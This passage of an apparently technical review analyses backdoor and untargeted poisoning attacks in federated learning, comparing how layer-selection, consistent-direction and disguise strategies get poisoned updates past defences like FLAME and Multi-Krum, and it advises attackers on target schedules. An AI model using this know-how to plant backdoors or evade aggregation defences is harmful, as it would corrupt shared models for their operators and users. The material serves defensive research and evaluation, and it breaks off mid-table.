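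The baseline looks fair in these tests. Zhuang and colleagues also reported non-IID results for 12 of the CIFAR-10 cases. In Yang and colleagues' rerun, layer substitution did better than in the original in 11 of them and was within half a point in the other. Yang and colleagues' IID experiments are less reassuring, because layer substitution averaged about 4% against FLARE on ResNet18, compared with 88% in the original paper.

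The two papers also report conflicting results for attackers who rarely take part. Yang and colleagues found that when the attacker acted only once every five rounds, their own attack remained effective but layer substitution lost nearly all its effect, especially on CIFAR-100. Zhuang and colleagues report that layer substitution still worked well on CIFAR-10 at that frequency.

With no defence, an ordinary backdoor that poisons every layer without limits reached 99.7% on CIFAR-100, against 61.9% for layer substitution. Yang and colleagues argue that layer substitution is weaker because it discards what the other layers learned about the backdoor. The CIFAR-100 result supports this, though layer substitution lost only 3 to 7 points on CIFAR-10.

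Layer substitution had a higher malicious acceptance rate (MAR) than layer-wise limits in eight of the 12 cases that Yang and colleagues measured, a lower rate in three and the same rate in one. On VGG19 under Multi-Metrics, the server accepted 80% of the malicious updates made by layer substitution and 60% of those made with layer-wise limits, but layer-wise limits produced the higher BSR. Leaving some layers unpoisoned does seem to help an update pass, but in these experiments the attacker gained more by making each accepted update stronger.

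The limits also helped attacks that optimise their triggers. Under FLAME, adding the limits raised IBA's BSR from 3% to 98% and A3FL's from 95% to nearly 100%.

### One limit or many

To test whether separate limits were necessary, Yang and colleagues compared them with a single limit on the length of the whole update, also taken from the previous round. Each cell shows the BSR, followed by the MAR where the defence filters updates.

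| Network and defence | No limit | One limit | A limit for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10, none | 98% | 90% | 96% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10, FLAME | 7%, MAR 1% | 46%, MAR 90% | 97%, MAR 90% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10, Multi-Metrics | 7%, MAR 1% | 84%, MAR 65% | 97%, MAR 67% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, none | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, FLAME | 7%, MAR 1% | 85%, MAR 89% | 98%, MAR 88% |
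| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, Multi-Metrics | 4%, MAR 1% | 96%, MAR 80% | 98%, MAR 79% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100, none | 100% | 73% | 97% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100, FLAME | 1%, MAR 1% | 86%, MAR 95% | 100%, MAR 97% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100, Multi-Metrics | 0%, MAR 1% | 95%, MAR 90% | 97%, MAR 92% |

Either kind of limit was enough to get the update accepted, and the MAR hardly differed between them, but more of the backdoor survived with separate limits. On VGG19 under FLAME, the server accepted 90% of malicious updates in both versions, but the BSR was 46% with one limit and 97% with separate limits. Small differences elsewhere in the table mean little, since the BSR of the full attack on VGG19 under Multi-Metrics was 97% in this table and 94.6% in the main comparison.

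Both defences in the table judge whole updates, so an attacker gains no advantage against them by making each layer look normal. The results therefore don't prove that layer-wise limits hide the attack better. The ablation is also consistent with the selection view, since the single limit may hurt the attack by shrinking the few backdoor-critical layers too much, while the other layers are irrelevant. Yang and colleagues didn't record which layers shrank the most.

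### Where the two views part

Zhuang and colleagues distinguish layers by how much the backdoor depends on them, while Yang and colleagues distinguish them by how much they normally change. The two groups disagree about whether an attacker has to leave some layers untouched.

Location matters when the attacker poisons only a few layers. In Zhuang and colleagues' control experiment on VGG19, with IID data and FLAME, the server accepted 98.5% of updates with randomly chosen non-critical layers poisoned and 100% of those with critical layers poisoned, but the BSR was 3% for the first and 84% for the second. An attacker who poisons every layer always includes the critical ones. The limits view can therefore hold even if location matters, as long as poisoning the other layers too puts the attacker at little disadvantage.

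Zhuang and colleagues' own results give some support to that claim. Layer substitution kept a high BSR when they also poisoned non-critical layers, up to 90% as many as the critical ones. But on ResNet18 with a fixed trigger, they found at most 10 of the 62 layers to be critical, so this would add no more than nine poisoned layers and leave at least 43 unpoisoned. They also tried limiting changes across the whole model with a single distance penalty, which beat layer substitution under FLAME but never got past Multi-Krum.

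An attacker can both choose layers and limit changes. Foroughi and colleagues select critical layers and also aim to keep the change to each one small. LaySelFL, the attack by Li and colleagues, poisons the layers it scores as sensitive and clips the rest.

The limits view may have a weakness, because shrinking a layer changes its length but not its direction. Continued training after each shrinking step may change the direction, and Yang and colleagues found that their updates stayed close to honest ones in angle as well as distance. However, FLTrust and FLAME, the angle-based defences in their main comparison, compare whole updates. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) presents AlignIns, a direction-based defence that they didn't test. It would count against the limits view if AlignIns rejected updates with layer-wise limits but accepted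 equally effective ones with only the critical layers poisoned.

*FedSurrogate* also compares directions one layer at a time. It divides the disagreement between clients in each layer by the median disagreement over all layers, then looks for layers that stand out. Three poisoned layers among dozens of honest ones might stand out, but an attacker who disturbs every layer to a similar degree also raises the median, so perhaps no layer would.

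The most direct test would take an update that changes every layer within layer-wise limits and replace its non-critical layers with honestly trained ones. If the BSR held and the server accepted the update more often, poisoning those layers would have been a needless risk, which would weaken the case for changing every layer. If the BSR fell and acceptance stayed the same, the result would weaken the case for poisoning only selected layers.

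## Whether to keep the same target or choose again each round

An attack usually lasts for many rounds, and the attacker can change the target set between rounds. Honest clients keep training the global model, so different layers may carry a backdoor in round 150 than in round 1. But an attacker who changes targets too often leaves each layer only partly poisoned, and honest clients' training then removes some of the poison.

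There are four basic schedules.

| Schedule | What the attacker gains | What the attacker risks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose once and keep the set | Poison builds up in the same place, and selection costs almost nothing | The set may stop suiting the model, and a defender has longer to find it |
| Choose again at a fixed interval | Most of the build-up, with occasional corrections | The set may be out of date for part of each interval |
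| Choose again every round | The set always suits the current model and is harder to trace | Poison spreads over more parameters, and noise in the selection rule can move the target for no good reason |
| Choose again only when the last attempt appears to have failed | The attacker keeps a set that works | The attacker may misjudge whether it worked |

The re-selection interval is different from what Yu and colleagues call the "attack interval", which is how often a malicious client takes part. They found that when the attacker took part only once every five rounds, layer substitution lost almost all its effect under RLR, while POLAR remained effective. This result doesn't show how well either attack works when it reuses an old target set.

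Choosing layers less often saves a modest amount of time. In Yu and colleagues' timings on ResNet18, an ordinary backdoor attack took 59 seconds and layer substitution took 88. Selection therefore takes at most 29 seconds, and probably less, because layer substitution also trains a clean copy of the model. Choosing layers every five rounds instead of every round would cut the total time by at most about a quarter.

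### How poison builds up

Suppose a network has 20 layers and the attacker poisons four of them in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 200 poisonings however the layers are chosen. If the attacker keeps the same four layers, it poisons each of them 50 times and never poisons the other 16. If it picks four at random each round, each layer has a 4 in 20 chance of being picked, so it is poisoned 10 times on average.

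Choosing new layers at random each round is even worse for a backdoor that needs two particular layers poisoned in the same update. The chance that a random set of four out of 20 layers includes both is $(4/20) \times (3/19)$, or about 3%. Over 50 rounds, this happens once or twice, compared with 50 times for a fixed set that contains both layers.

Honest training limits the build-up. If it removes 10% of the accumulated poison per round, a layer in the fixed set levels off at about 10 doses and a layer under random renewal at about 2. The ratio is still five to one, but the fixed set gets nearly 90% of the way to its limit in the first 20 rounds, so in this example an attacker who changed sets every 20 or 30 rounds would lose much less than one who changed every round.

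A serious attacker would not choose layers at random, though. If a selection rule picks the same three layers in all 50 rounds and only the fourth varies, those three are still poisoned 50 times each, and the other 17 about three times each. The disadvantage of choosing again therefore depends on how much the new set differs from the old one, and the published findings on that point seem to conflict.

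### The conflicting evidence on critical layers

| Source | Setting | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | ResNet18, IID data, plain averaging | Critical sets are similar from round to round, but choosing more often raises the backdoor success rate (BSR), and reusing the first round's set throughout gives only 37.9% |
| Foroughi and colleagues | ResNet18, non-IID data, FLAME | Longer intervals have no significant effect on the BSR |
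| Yu and colleagues | ResNet18, non-IID data | The rule-based choice moves among many layers |

The drop that Zhuang and colleagues found is large. In their main experiments with the same network, data and plain averaging, the attack that chose layers every round averaged 95%, while an ordinary backdoor that poisoned every layer averaged 70%. An attacker who kept the first round's set would therefore have done better by poisoning every layer.

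This is odd if the critical sets are as similar from round to round as Zhuang and colleagues report. Slow drift could explain it. If a set has five layers and one of them changes every 20 rounds, consecutive sets are nearly always identical, but after 100 rounds the set may share no layers with the original.

The overlap must have become quite small, judging by the test that removed a random 60% of the critical layers. The BSR stayed at about 80% in that test, so a first-round set that still contained 40% of the current critical layers might be expected to do about as well. The comparison is loose, however, because the paper doesn't specify whether the removed layers changed from round to round. If they did, every critical layer was still poisoned in some rounds, whereas an attacker who keeps a fixed set never poisons the critical layers outside it.

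Foroughi and colleagues attribute their result to critical layers generally staying consistent throughout training. They recommend choosing layers periodically, for example every five rounds, to save time and reduce the chance of detection. They compared the BSR at different intervals but not the malicious acceptance rate (MAR), so their experiment supports only the claim about time.

### Whether a wandering choice is a weakness

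Yu and colleagues plotted the layers that each attack chose during training. Layer substitution chose a wide range of layers, and the number fluctuated. POLAR chose fewer and fewer layers and settled on particular ones. The researchers regard the fluctuation as a fault of layer substitution, which is rule-based, and take POLAR's settling as a sign that it is more likely to find the critical layers.

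But POLAR would tend to settle on a set of layers whether or not they were the right ones. Each round starts from the probabilities learned in the previous one, and the penalty on large sets makes it hard for a layer to recover once its probability has dropped. Under the paper's settings, a layer's probability $p$ rises on average only if $p\,d > 0.2$, where $d$ is the amount the layer adds to the BSR, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since $d$ can't exceed 1, a layer whose probability has fallen below 20% will on average keep falling, even if the backdoor later depends on it entirely. A layer that makes no difference at first falls to that level after about 21 learning steps, early in the third round. POLAR nominally chooses again every round, but under these settings it behaves more like an attack that chooses in the first few rounds and then only drops layers.

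The paper's main text describes this carry-over, but its pseudocode sets every layer's starting value to 0.5 whenever the selection procedure runs. If the experiments used the pseudocode version, POLAR's steady choices would be better evidence that the same layers stay critical, because the method would have found them from scratch each time.

POLAR's higher BSR also doesn't show whether stability helps. Its choice of layers changes less between rounds than layer substitution's, but it also picks different layers, and either difference could explain the gain. An experimenter could test stability separately by finding the layers that layer substitution picks most often, poisoning those same layers in every round, and checking whether the BSR rises.

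The chosen layers may also change between rounds more because different malicious clients are choosing than because the model has changed. Consecutive choices can come from clients testing on different data. With non-IID data, which Yu and colleagues used, two clients could choose different layers even for the same global model. Malicious clients that can communicate could avoid this by agreeing on a set of layers or pooling their test results.

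### The search schedules in the pill attack

Guo and colleagues, who confine an untargeted attack to a narrow path through the network, considered three schedules for finding that path.

In a one-time search, the attacker finds a path in the initial global model and keeps it throughout training. This gives the poison time to build up, but the path may become less effective as training changes which parameters matter. In a repeated search, the attacker looks for a path every round. This alters more of the model and makes the path harder to trace, but Guo and colleagues expect the constant changes to weaken the attack. An adaptive search is a compromise in which the malicious client checks whether the global model has moved along the path in nearly the same direction as the client's last update. If it hasn't, the client assumes the attack failed and searches again.

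They also let the convolutional layers and the fully connected layers follow different schedules. That gives nine combinations, of which they kept six.

| Pattern | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adaptive | Adaptive |
| 2 | One-time | One-time |
| 3 | Adaptive | Repeated |
| 4 | Repeated | Adaptive |
| 5 | Adaptive | One-time |
| 6 | One-time | Adaptive |

The six don't include repeated search throughout the network, or either combination of repeated search in one part with one-time search in the other. Guo and colleagues don't explain why they left out these three, so the omission is only a weak hint that repeated search performed badly.

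The paper reports only the best schedule's result in each case, so its error rates can't be used to tell which schedule works best. On Fashion-MNIST with IID data, the pill raised the error rate by an average of 0.274. An attacker would need to know the best schedule for each defence in advance to achieve that gain, but the paper's attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses. Noise inflates the figure further. If the six schedules were equally good and chance moved each result by about 0.02, the best result would be about 0.025 too high on average.

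The schedules may also differ less in practice than in theory. The starting neuron stays the same throughout training, so repeating the search can change only the later part of the path. The attack also shrinks the weights that connect the path to the rest of the network towards zero. Suppose the starting neuron has connections of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 to the next layer, and the attacker follows the 0.9 connection. If the attack works, the other two shrink, and the next search will probably follow the same connection again. The path will probably change only if the poisoning lowers the 0.9 far enough.

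The adaptive search has the opposite problem, because it can treat a successful attack as a failure. Suppose that ten of 50 clients are malicious and send the same change to the path, while the average honest change is equally long and at right angles to it. Under plain averaging, the server accepts every change, but the cosine similarity between the global model's movement and the malicious change is only 0.24, where 1 means the same direction. The malicious client would conclude that the attack had failed and look for a new path. When honest clients strongly influence the path, an adaptive search may therefore run almost as often as a repeated one.

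### Keeping one direction throughout training

The best evidence for consistency across rounds comes from an attack that doesn't choose particular parts of the model to poison. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) argues that earlier untargeted attacks underperform because they compute each round's malicious updates separately. The updates may increase a parameter in one round and decrease it in the next, so the changes cancel out.

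They measured this with the "flipping rate", the share of parameters whose malicious change has the opposite sign from the round before. A rate of 50% would mean the signs were random from one round to the next. They tested two existing attacks on a digit classifier trained on MNIST, with the trimmed mean as the defence. The flipping rate of MPAF, which pushes the global model towards a random model, was always above 35%. For the Fang attack, which works against the direction of honest training, the flipping rate was around 10% and the error rate was high for nearly the first 1,000 rounds. The flipping rate then rose above 40%, and the global model became accurate again.

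A parameter moves farther when its updates keep the same direction. In a simple model where it moves one step per round for 50 rounds, it ends up 50 steps from where it started if it never changes direction. If it has a 10% chance of reversing each round, it typically ends up about 20 steps away, and with a 40% chance, only about 9.

The change during the Fang attack doesn't prove that flipping caused the recovery, because the model's convergence could have caused both. As honest updates get smaller and noisier, an attack that pushes in the opposite direction will change direction more often, and it may also become less effective for other reasons.

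Xie and colleagues therefore designed PoisonedFL, which picks a random plus or minus sign for every parameter at the start and keeps those signs throughout training. The attacker doesn't need to know the honest clients' data, because a large enough move in almost any random direction ruins a model. The attacker varies the size of the changes from round to round so that the updates don't stand out.

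The attack also responds to failure, but it makes smaller changes instead of choosing a new direction. The client counts how many parameters moved the way the attack was pushing them over the last 50 rounds. If the attack had no influence, about half would match by chance. In a model with 1.66 million parameters, a match of about 50.1% is enough to pass the test at the paper's 1% significance level, if the parameters move independently. The two attacks therefore define failure very differently, since this client backs off only when there is almost no sign of influence, while the pill attack searches again unless the match is close.

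Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets, with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, under plain averaging and eight defences. In 29 of the 45 cases, the global model ended up close to random guessing or worse. The smallest increase in the error rate was about 16 percentage points. Some of this success may come from how PoisonedFL adjusts the size of the changes. Older attacks do this differently, so comparing them with PoisonedFL doesn't isolate the effect of a constant direction. Mouri and colleagues point out that a server that verifies its clients may detect fake ones.

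Pushing in the same direction every round helps an attacker get past FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates don't follow from their earlier ones. But it can also expose the attacker, because honest clients don't keep the same signs for hundreds of rounds. Xie and colleagues built a defence that checks for this, then got around it by flipping a small, random portion of the signs in each round, with only a minor loss of effectiveness. The loss is small because a parameter with a 5% chance of going the wrong way in any round still moves an average of 45 steps in the intended direction over 50 rounds.

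### How far the lesson applies to location

If an attacker poisons layer A and then switches to layer B, both doses remain in the model until honest training removes them. Reversing the direction of an attack, by contrast, cancels earlier poison. In the example with 20 layers, suppose each dose moves a layer by one unit. After 50 rounds without honest repair, the total distance from an unpoisoned model would be as follows.

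| Target set | Direction within each layer | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Constant | 100 |
| Random every round | Constant | About 46 |
| Fixed | Random every round | About 14 |

Changing the location at random reduces how far the attacker moves the model by about half, while changing the direction at random reduces it by about 86%. PoisonedFL's success is therefore weak evidence for keeping the same layers, but much stronger evidence that an attacker who keeps them should also push them in the same direction each round. A malicious client that retrains its poisoned copy from the current global model every round may not push in a consistent direction, even with a fixed target set.

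How far an attack moves the model also matters less for a backdoor than for an attack that only has to ruin the model. PoisonedFL, an attack of the second kind, does more damage the further it moves the model in a random direction. A backdoor needs a particular change, and once the trigger works, moving the model further adds little and may expose the attack. But a backdoor may depend on several layers working together, in which case poisoning different layers in different rounds could be useless even if the changes don't cancel each other out.

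The main argument for attacking the same layers every round is that honest clients would repair any layers the attacker abandoned. In the Neurotoxin experiments on next-word prediction, however, ordinary backdoors lasted 44 to 124 rounds after the attack stopped. If abandoned layers recover that slowly, an attacker could return to them after several rounds and find much of the poison still there.

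### What could reconcile the findings

The similar sets that Zhuang and colleagues report and the wandering that Yu and colleagues object to could be the same behaviour. Suppose four layers of ResNet18 are always critical and, because of noise, the fifth is chosen at random from the other 58 each round. Consecutive sets would always share at least four layers. Yet over 200 rounds, about 60 of the network's 62 layers would be targeted at least once, and a plot of every choice would look chaotic. If this is what happens, the wandering does little harm to the attack, because the four important layers are still poisoned every round.

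The threshold for adding layers could affect how much the selection changes from round to round. Zhuang et al. and Yu et al. set it at 95% of the poisoned model's BSR, and Foroughi et al. at 80%. The last few points of BSR are likely to come from layers with small effects, whose ranking is the most vulnerable to noise. A lower threshold leaves out many of these layers, which would make the selection more stable.

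The first round is also an unusually bad time to choose, because the global model is untrained or nearly so and changes fastest early in training. A set chosen then may have little to do with the layers that matter later. This would explain how reusing the first round's set could fail badly while choosing again every five or ten rounds did no harm. The problem in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment would then be choosing too early rather than keeping the set for too long. But they also found that choosing more often raised the BSR, so a poor first choice may not be the whole explanation.

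The Layer Smoothing Attack could also tolerate an outdated set of layers better than the original attack, because its retraining step may put the backdoor into layers that a fresh analysis would no longer pick. The original attack has no such step, so if the poisoned training puts the backdoor in other layers, the transplanted layers won't contain it.

The two experiments also used different defences, which changes how much each malicious update counts. Under plain averaging with ten equally weighted clients, one malicious update makes up a tenth of the result. When Foroughi and colleagues ran their attack against FLAME on ResNet18, the server accepted 59% of honest updates, or about five of the nine in each round, so an accepted malicious update made up about a sixth of the average. With this larger share, the attack can work with a less suitable target set, although FLAME's clipping and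 added noise weaken it.

One experiment could test these explanations. The attacker would choose a set of layers in round 1, 10, 50 or 100 and keep it from then on, and the results would be compared with those from choosing again every round. If sets chosen after round 10 worked as well as sets chosen every round, the 37.9% would be due to the early model. If even a set chosen in round 100 soon lost its effect, that would mean the critical layers keep changing. Running the experiment with and without the retraining step, under both plain averaging and FLAME, would test the other differences.

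The experiment should record the MAR as well as the BSR, because the supposed advantage of changing targets is that it makes the attack harder to detect. If the server checks whole updates and examines each round separately, the attacker has no reason to change targets, since a set of layers that passed in one round is likely to pass in the next. Changing makes more sense against a server that keeps a record of which layers looked suspicious, but changing layers has a drawback for the defender too. The server in *FedSurrogate* chooses new layers each round to group clients, but uses a fixed set for the scores it accumulates over time, because changing layers would make those scores noisy.

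Until someone measures acceptance under each schedule, an attacker's most defensible choice is to wait until the model's early changes have slowed, select a set, and check it occasionally. Researchers who test a defence should not rely only on a target set chosen in the first round. On Zhuang and colleagues' figures, such an attack would reach less than half the BSR of one that chose again every round, so the defence could appear to stop an attack that was already failing.

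## Whether a small target escapes checks on the whole update

An attacker who poisons only a few layers expects ordinary variation in the rest of the model to hide the change. *FedSurrogate* builds its defence around individual layers for the same reason: comparing whole updates dilutes the signs of an attack across millions of clean parameters.

If a model has a million parameters and each one varies between honest clients with a standard deviation of 0.01, two honest updates are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 10^6 \times 0.01^2} \approx 14.14$ apart. If an attacker shifts 5,000 of the parameters by 0.05 each, the squared distance grows by $5{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 12.5$, from 200 to 212.5, so the distance rises by only 3%, to 14.58. Over those 5,000 parameters alone, the distance rises from 1.0 to 3.7. The table adds two other changes for comparison.

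| Change to the update | Distance over all parameters | Distance over the 5,000 alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.14 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 parameters by 0.05 each | 14.58 | 3.7 |
| All million parameters by 0.00354 each | 14.58 | 1.03 |
| 5,000 parameters by 1 each | 72.1 | 70.7 |

The distance over the whole update depends only on the total change, so shifting 5,000 parameters noticeably can produce the same distance as shifting all of them slightly. A small target helps the attacker escape this check only if it keeps the total change small. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that checks on single parameters can miss a change that is small in every parameter but large overall.

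Krum's mathematical guarantee doesn't rule out an attack on a small target either. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) restates its condition as $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|$, where $g$ is the expected honest update, $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\eta$ depends on the number of clients and attackers. With ten updates, one of them malicious, $\eta$ is about 4.8, so in the example $g$ must be longer than 48. When the condition holds, the guarantee only limits the angle between $g$ and the update Krum selects. If $g$ has length 100, the limit is about 29 degrees, and shifting 5,000 parameters by 0.05 turns an update of that length by only about 2 degrees.

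However, a 3% rise is not always small enough to hide. If parameters varied independently, the differences would average out over a million of them, and nearly every pair of honest updates would be between 14.11 and 14.17 apart. A poisoned update 14.58 away from the honest ones would then be an obvious outlier, and Multi-Krum would rank it last. Dilution hides the poisoned update only if some honest updates are several per cent further out than others, for instance because the clients hold different data.

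### Acceptance under Multi-Krum and FLAME

Zhuang and colleagues measured how often servers accepted their layer substitution attack and BadNets, which poisons every layer. The server sampled ten of their 100 clients in each round, always including exactly one of the ten malicious ones. These are the malicious acceptance rates (MAR):

| Network and data | Multi-Krum, BadNets | Multi-Krum, selected layers | FLAME, BadNets | FLAME, selected layers |
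|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, IID | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% | 100% |
| VGG19, non-IID | 10.1% | 91.0% | 16.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet18, IID | 0% | 94.4% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| ResNet18, non-IID | 3.0% | 93.0% | 5.6% | 93.0% |
| Small network, IID | 0% | 68.1% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Small network, non-IID | 0% | 78.1% | 0.3% | 100% |

In tests of DBA, which splits the trigger into pieces but still changes the whole model, the server never accepted more than about 12% of the attack's updates.

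The acceptance rates for selected layers are too high for dilution alone to explain. Multi-Krum kept four of the ten updates in each round, so a malicious update that looked like an honest one would get through about 40% of the time. FLAME's largest cluster had to contain at least six updates, so the same update would get through FLAME 60% of the time or a little more. On VGG19 with non-IID data, Multi-Krum accepted 91% of malicious updates and 34% of honest ones, so the malicious updates must have been closer to the centre than most honest ones. Poisoning a few layers would normally move an update away from the centre, so something else in the attack must have moved it back.

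Dilution does even less to explain how the attack passes the checks in the small network, because the critical layer makes up nearly the whole model. The attacker had to weaken the poisoned layers to avoid detection. With IID data, Multi-Krum caught the attack when these layers kept more than 70% of their strength, and FLAME caught it when they kept more than 60%.

Non-IID data also had a more mixed effect than the dilution argument implies. Acceptance of BadNets rose slightly, as expected if more variation between honest clients makes a malicious update easier to hide. But acceptance of the selected-layer attack fell on the two larger networks, probably because the attacker's own data are a poorer guide to honest updates when clients' data differ more. With even more skewed data (0.7 or 0.8 on the paper's scale, where the usual setting is 0.5), the attack still worked against FLAME but failed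 against Multi-Krum. The model's ordinary accuracy was below 40% in those failed runs, so it may not have been learning either task properly.

### How much the disguise contributes

After choosing which layers to poison, the client in Zhuang and colleagues' attack makes the rest of its update imitate honest models. It also simulates the server's check locally and targets fewer layers if the update fails. Removing both measures cut the acceptance rate of its updates from 93% to 51.8%.

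| Imitates honest models | Shrinks the target set | MAR | Backdoor success rate (BSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Yes | No | 76.0% | 87.4% |
| No | Yes | 66.5% | 93.4% |
| No | No | 51.8% | 87.6% |

The paper's text gives these as results for VGG19, but the table labels them ResNet18 with non-IID data and doesn't name the defence. The defence was probably Multi-Krum, since the top acceptance rate, 93.01%, matches the main Multi-Krum result for that network to two decimal places.

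If BadNets can serve as the baseline, the starting acceptance rate is 3%. Poisoning selected layers without either disguise measure raised acceptance by about 49 percentage points, to 51.8%, and using both measures added another 41. The 51.8% rate is fairly close to the 40% expected of an update that resembles honest ones. A small target therefore seems to make a malicious update about as acceptable as an honest one, and the disguise measures seem to make it more acceptable.

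It is debatable whether shrinking the set counts as disguise, since it also makes the target smaller. Imitating honest models is more clearly a disguise, and it added 24 points when the set was not shrunk and 27 when it was.

Getting more malicious updates accepted made little difference to the backdoor's success. The BSR stayed between 87% and 94% in all four versions, although the server rejected nearly half of the malicious updates in one of them. An attack can evidently keep a backdoor in place when only about half of its updates are accepted. But the attack failed when Zhuang and colleagues reduced the malicious share of clients to 1%, which meant one attempt every ten rounds.

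### Poisoning the wrong layers

A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the attacker has found the right layers. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with IID data and a server running FLAME. They had malicious clients poison as many layers as in the usual attack, but choose them at random from the non-critical ones.

| Network | Layers poisoned | MAR | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | All (BadNets) | 0% | 2.58% |
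| VGG19 | Random non-critical | 98.5% | 3.36% |
| VGG19 | Critical | 100% | 83.86% |
| ResNet18 | All (BadNets) | 0.17% | 3.33% |
| ResNet18 | Random non-critical | 98.5% | 46.48% |
| ResNet18 | Critical | 100% | 89.9% |

The 0% for BadNets on VGG19 comes from the paper's main results. The table for this experiment lists 16.58%, which is the main table's figure for non-IID data. The text about the experiment also swaps the two networks' acceptance rates. Neither mistake affects the comparison between random and critical layers.

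On VGG19, BadNets failed because FLAME rejected its updates. The random attack failed because the layers it poisoned didn't carry the backdoor, even though FLAME accepted almost all of its updates. Acceptance therefore depends mainly on keeping the target small and disguising the update, while planting a backdoor also depends on which layers the attacker poisons. A defender who looks only at acceptance rates would rate the random attack as almost equal to the attack that targets the layers carrying the backdoor.

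On ResNet18 the distinction is much weaker. Targeting a few random layers instead of the whole model raised the BSR by 43 points, and targeting critical layers instead of random ones raised it by another 43. An attacker who chose layers at random would still have planted a backdoor that worked on nearly half of the triggered inputs.

This has at least two possible explanations. Layer substitution analysis can miss layers that can stand in for each other, so some of ResNet18's supposedly non-critical layers may be able to carry the backdoor. If the clients drew new layers every round, they may also have poisoned much of the network during training. Repeating the experiment with the same random set of layers in every round would help separate these explanations.

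The control is weak because it matches the number of layers but not their size. About two-thirds of ResNet18's 62 layers, by Zhuang and colleagues' count, are biases or batch normalisation parameters with at most 512 numbers each. Critical layers are almost always tables of weights, which are much larger. The paper doesn't specify whether the random draw left out the tiny layers. If it included them, the random attack may have changed far fewer parameters, which would make it more likely to be accepted and less likely to work.

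Zhuang and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned layers, and poisoning critical layers always gave a higher BSR than poisoning the same number of non-critical ones. This supports their view that location matters, but the comparison again doesn't control for size. A fairer control would use non-critical layers with roughly as many parameters as the critical set, or scale the poison so that both updates were equally far from an honest one.

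### Small targets that fail and large ones that pass

A malicious update that changes few parameters can still be rejected. Zhuang and colleagues tested Qi and colleagues' subnetwork attack, which overwrites a narrow path through the model, in a federated setting. The attack changed only 3% of ResNet18's parameters. With IID data, its backdoor success rate (BSR) was 98% under plain averaging, but 3% under Multi-Krum and 4% under FLAME. Layer substitution reached a BSR of at least 95% under all three.

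This is like the last row of the distance example, where the attacker changes few parameters but changes each one a lot. The subnetwork attack doesn't limit how far its new weights can be from the old ones. FedPerturb and the pill attack, which do control the size of the whole update, got past Multi-Krum with even smaller targets.

A change to the whole model can also pass if it is small enough. When Zhuang and colleagues added a distance penalty to an attack on every layer of ResNet18, FLAME accepted 66% of its updates and the backdoor success rate (BSR) reached 94%, slightly above the 90% from attacking only selected layers. A much stricter penalty raised acceptance to 85% but cut the BSR to 4%, because too little of the backdoor was left.

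Multi-Krum rejected all of these updates, however strict the penalty. Those tests used IID data, which makes honest updates more alike, and Multi-Krum accepts only the four most central updates. A malicious update could therefore be excluded every time even if it were only slightly farther from the others. Selecting layers had a clear advantage here, although the layer attack also benefited from imitating honest models.

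### Cases where selecting layers did not help

Zhuang and colleagues' main tables compare layer substitution with BadNets on three networks, under plain averaging and six defences, with IID and non-IID data. BadNets had the higher average BSR in 10 of the 42 comparisons. In two of the ten, on the small network under RLR, BadNets barely worked and layer substitution didn't work at all. Another four were under FLTrust, where the results of layer substitution often varied greatly between runs. These are the other four:

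| Network and data | Defence | BadNets | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, non-IID | FLDetector | 95.4% | 86.7% |
| VGG19, non-IID | FLARE | 94.5% | 70.2% |
| Small network, IID | None | 100% | 80.8% |
| Small network, non-IID | None | 99.9% | 78.8% |

On the small network there was no defence to evade, so holding back only weakened the backdoor.

Something similar may have happened on VGG19. With IID data, BadNets had failed on that model, with a BSR of 5% under FLDetector and 2% under FLARE. The variation in non-IID data may have prevented these defences from recognising the poisoned updates, so the attacker would have had no reason to limit the poisoning. Zhuang and colleagues don't report acceptance rates for either defence, so this explanation can't be checked.

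DBA did even better on the small network, reaching a BSR of essentially 100% under FLTrust, FLDetector and FLARE with both kinds of data and beating layer substitution each time. The paper's text lists FLDetector and FLARE among the defences that stopped DBA on this network with IID data, but its table shows a BSR of 100% under both.

Individual figures in these tables may be unreliable. The non-IID results for DBA on the small network under RLR are identical to those for DBA on VGG19 under FLAME, including the ordinary accuracy of 63.3%. That accuracy is far below the small network's other results, so someone probably copied the VGG19 figures into the small network's entry by mistake.

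### Whether later experiments agree

Foroughi and colleagues evidently reused Zhuang and colleagues' published figures for BadNets and DBA, so their BadNets results aren't independent confirmation. For every defence that both papers cover, the figures for these two attacks are the same apart from rounding and one accuracy, which changed from 87.58% to 97.58%.

Yu and colleagues reran the attacks, as did Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *FedBAP*, which introduces a defence that trains clients' models to rely less on triggers. Both studies used 100 clients, 10% of them malicious. Each cell gives the average BSR on non-IID data, first for BadNets and then for the attack on selected layers.

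| Network and defence | Zhuang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, FLDetector | 95% / 87% | 17% / 85% | Not tested |
| VGG19, FLARE | 94% / 70% | 46% / 65% | Not tested |
| Small network, none | 100% / 79% | 100% / 81% | Not tested |
| VGG19, Multi-Krum | 8% / 76% | 7% / 41% | 22% / 62% |
| ResNet18, Multi-Krum | 4% / 90% | 4% / 88% | 56% / 21% |
| VGG19, FLAME | 8% / 61% | 8% / 60% | 79% / 71% |
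| ResNet18, FLAME | 7% / 90% | 8% / 93% | 93% / 96% |

BadNets' advantage on VGG19 disappeared in Yu and colleagues' rerun. The rerun did reproduce the result on the small network, which is the best-supported case of layer selection hurting the attacker.

Both reruns of layer substitution found lower acceptance than the original.

| Network, defence and data | Zhuang and colleagues | Rerun |
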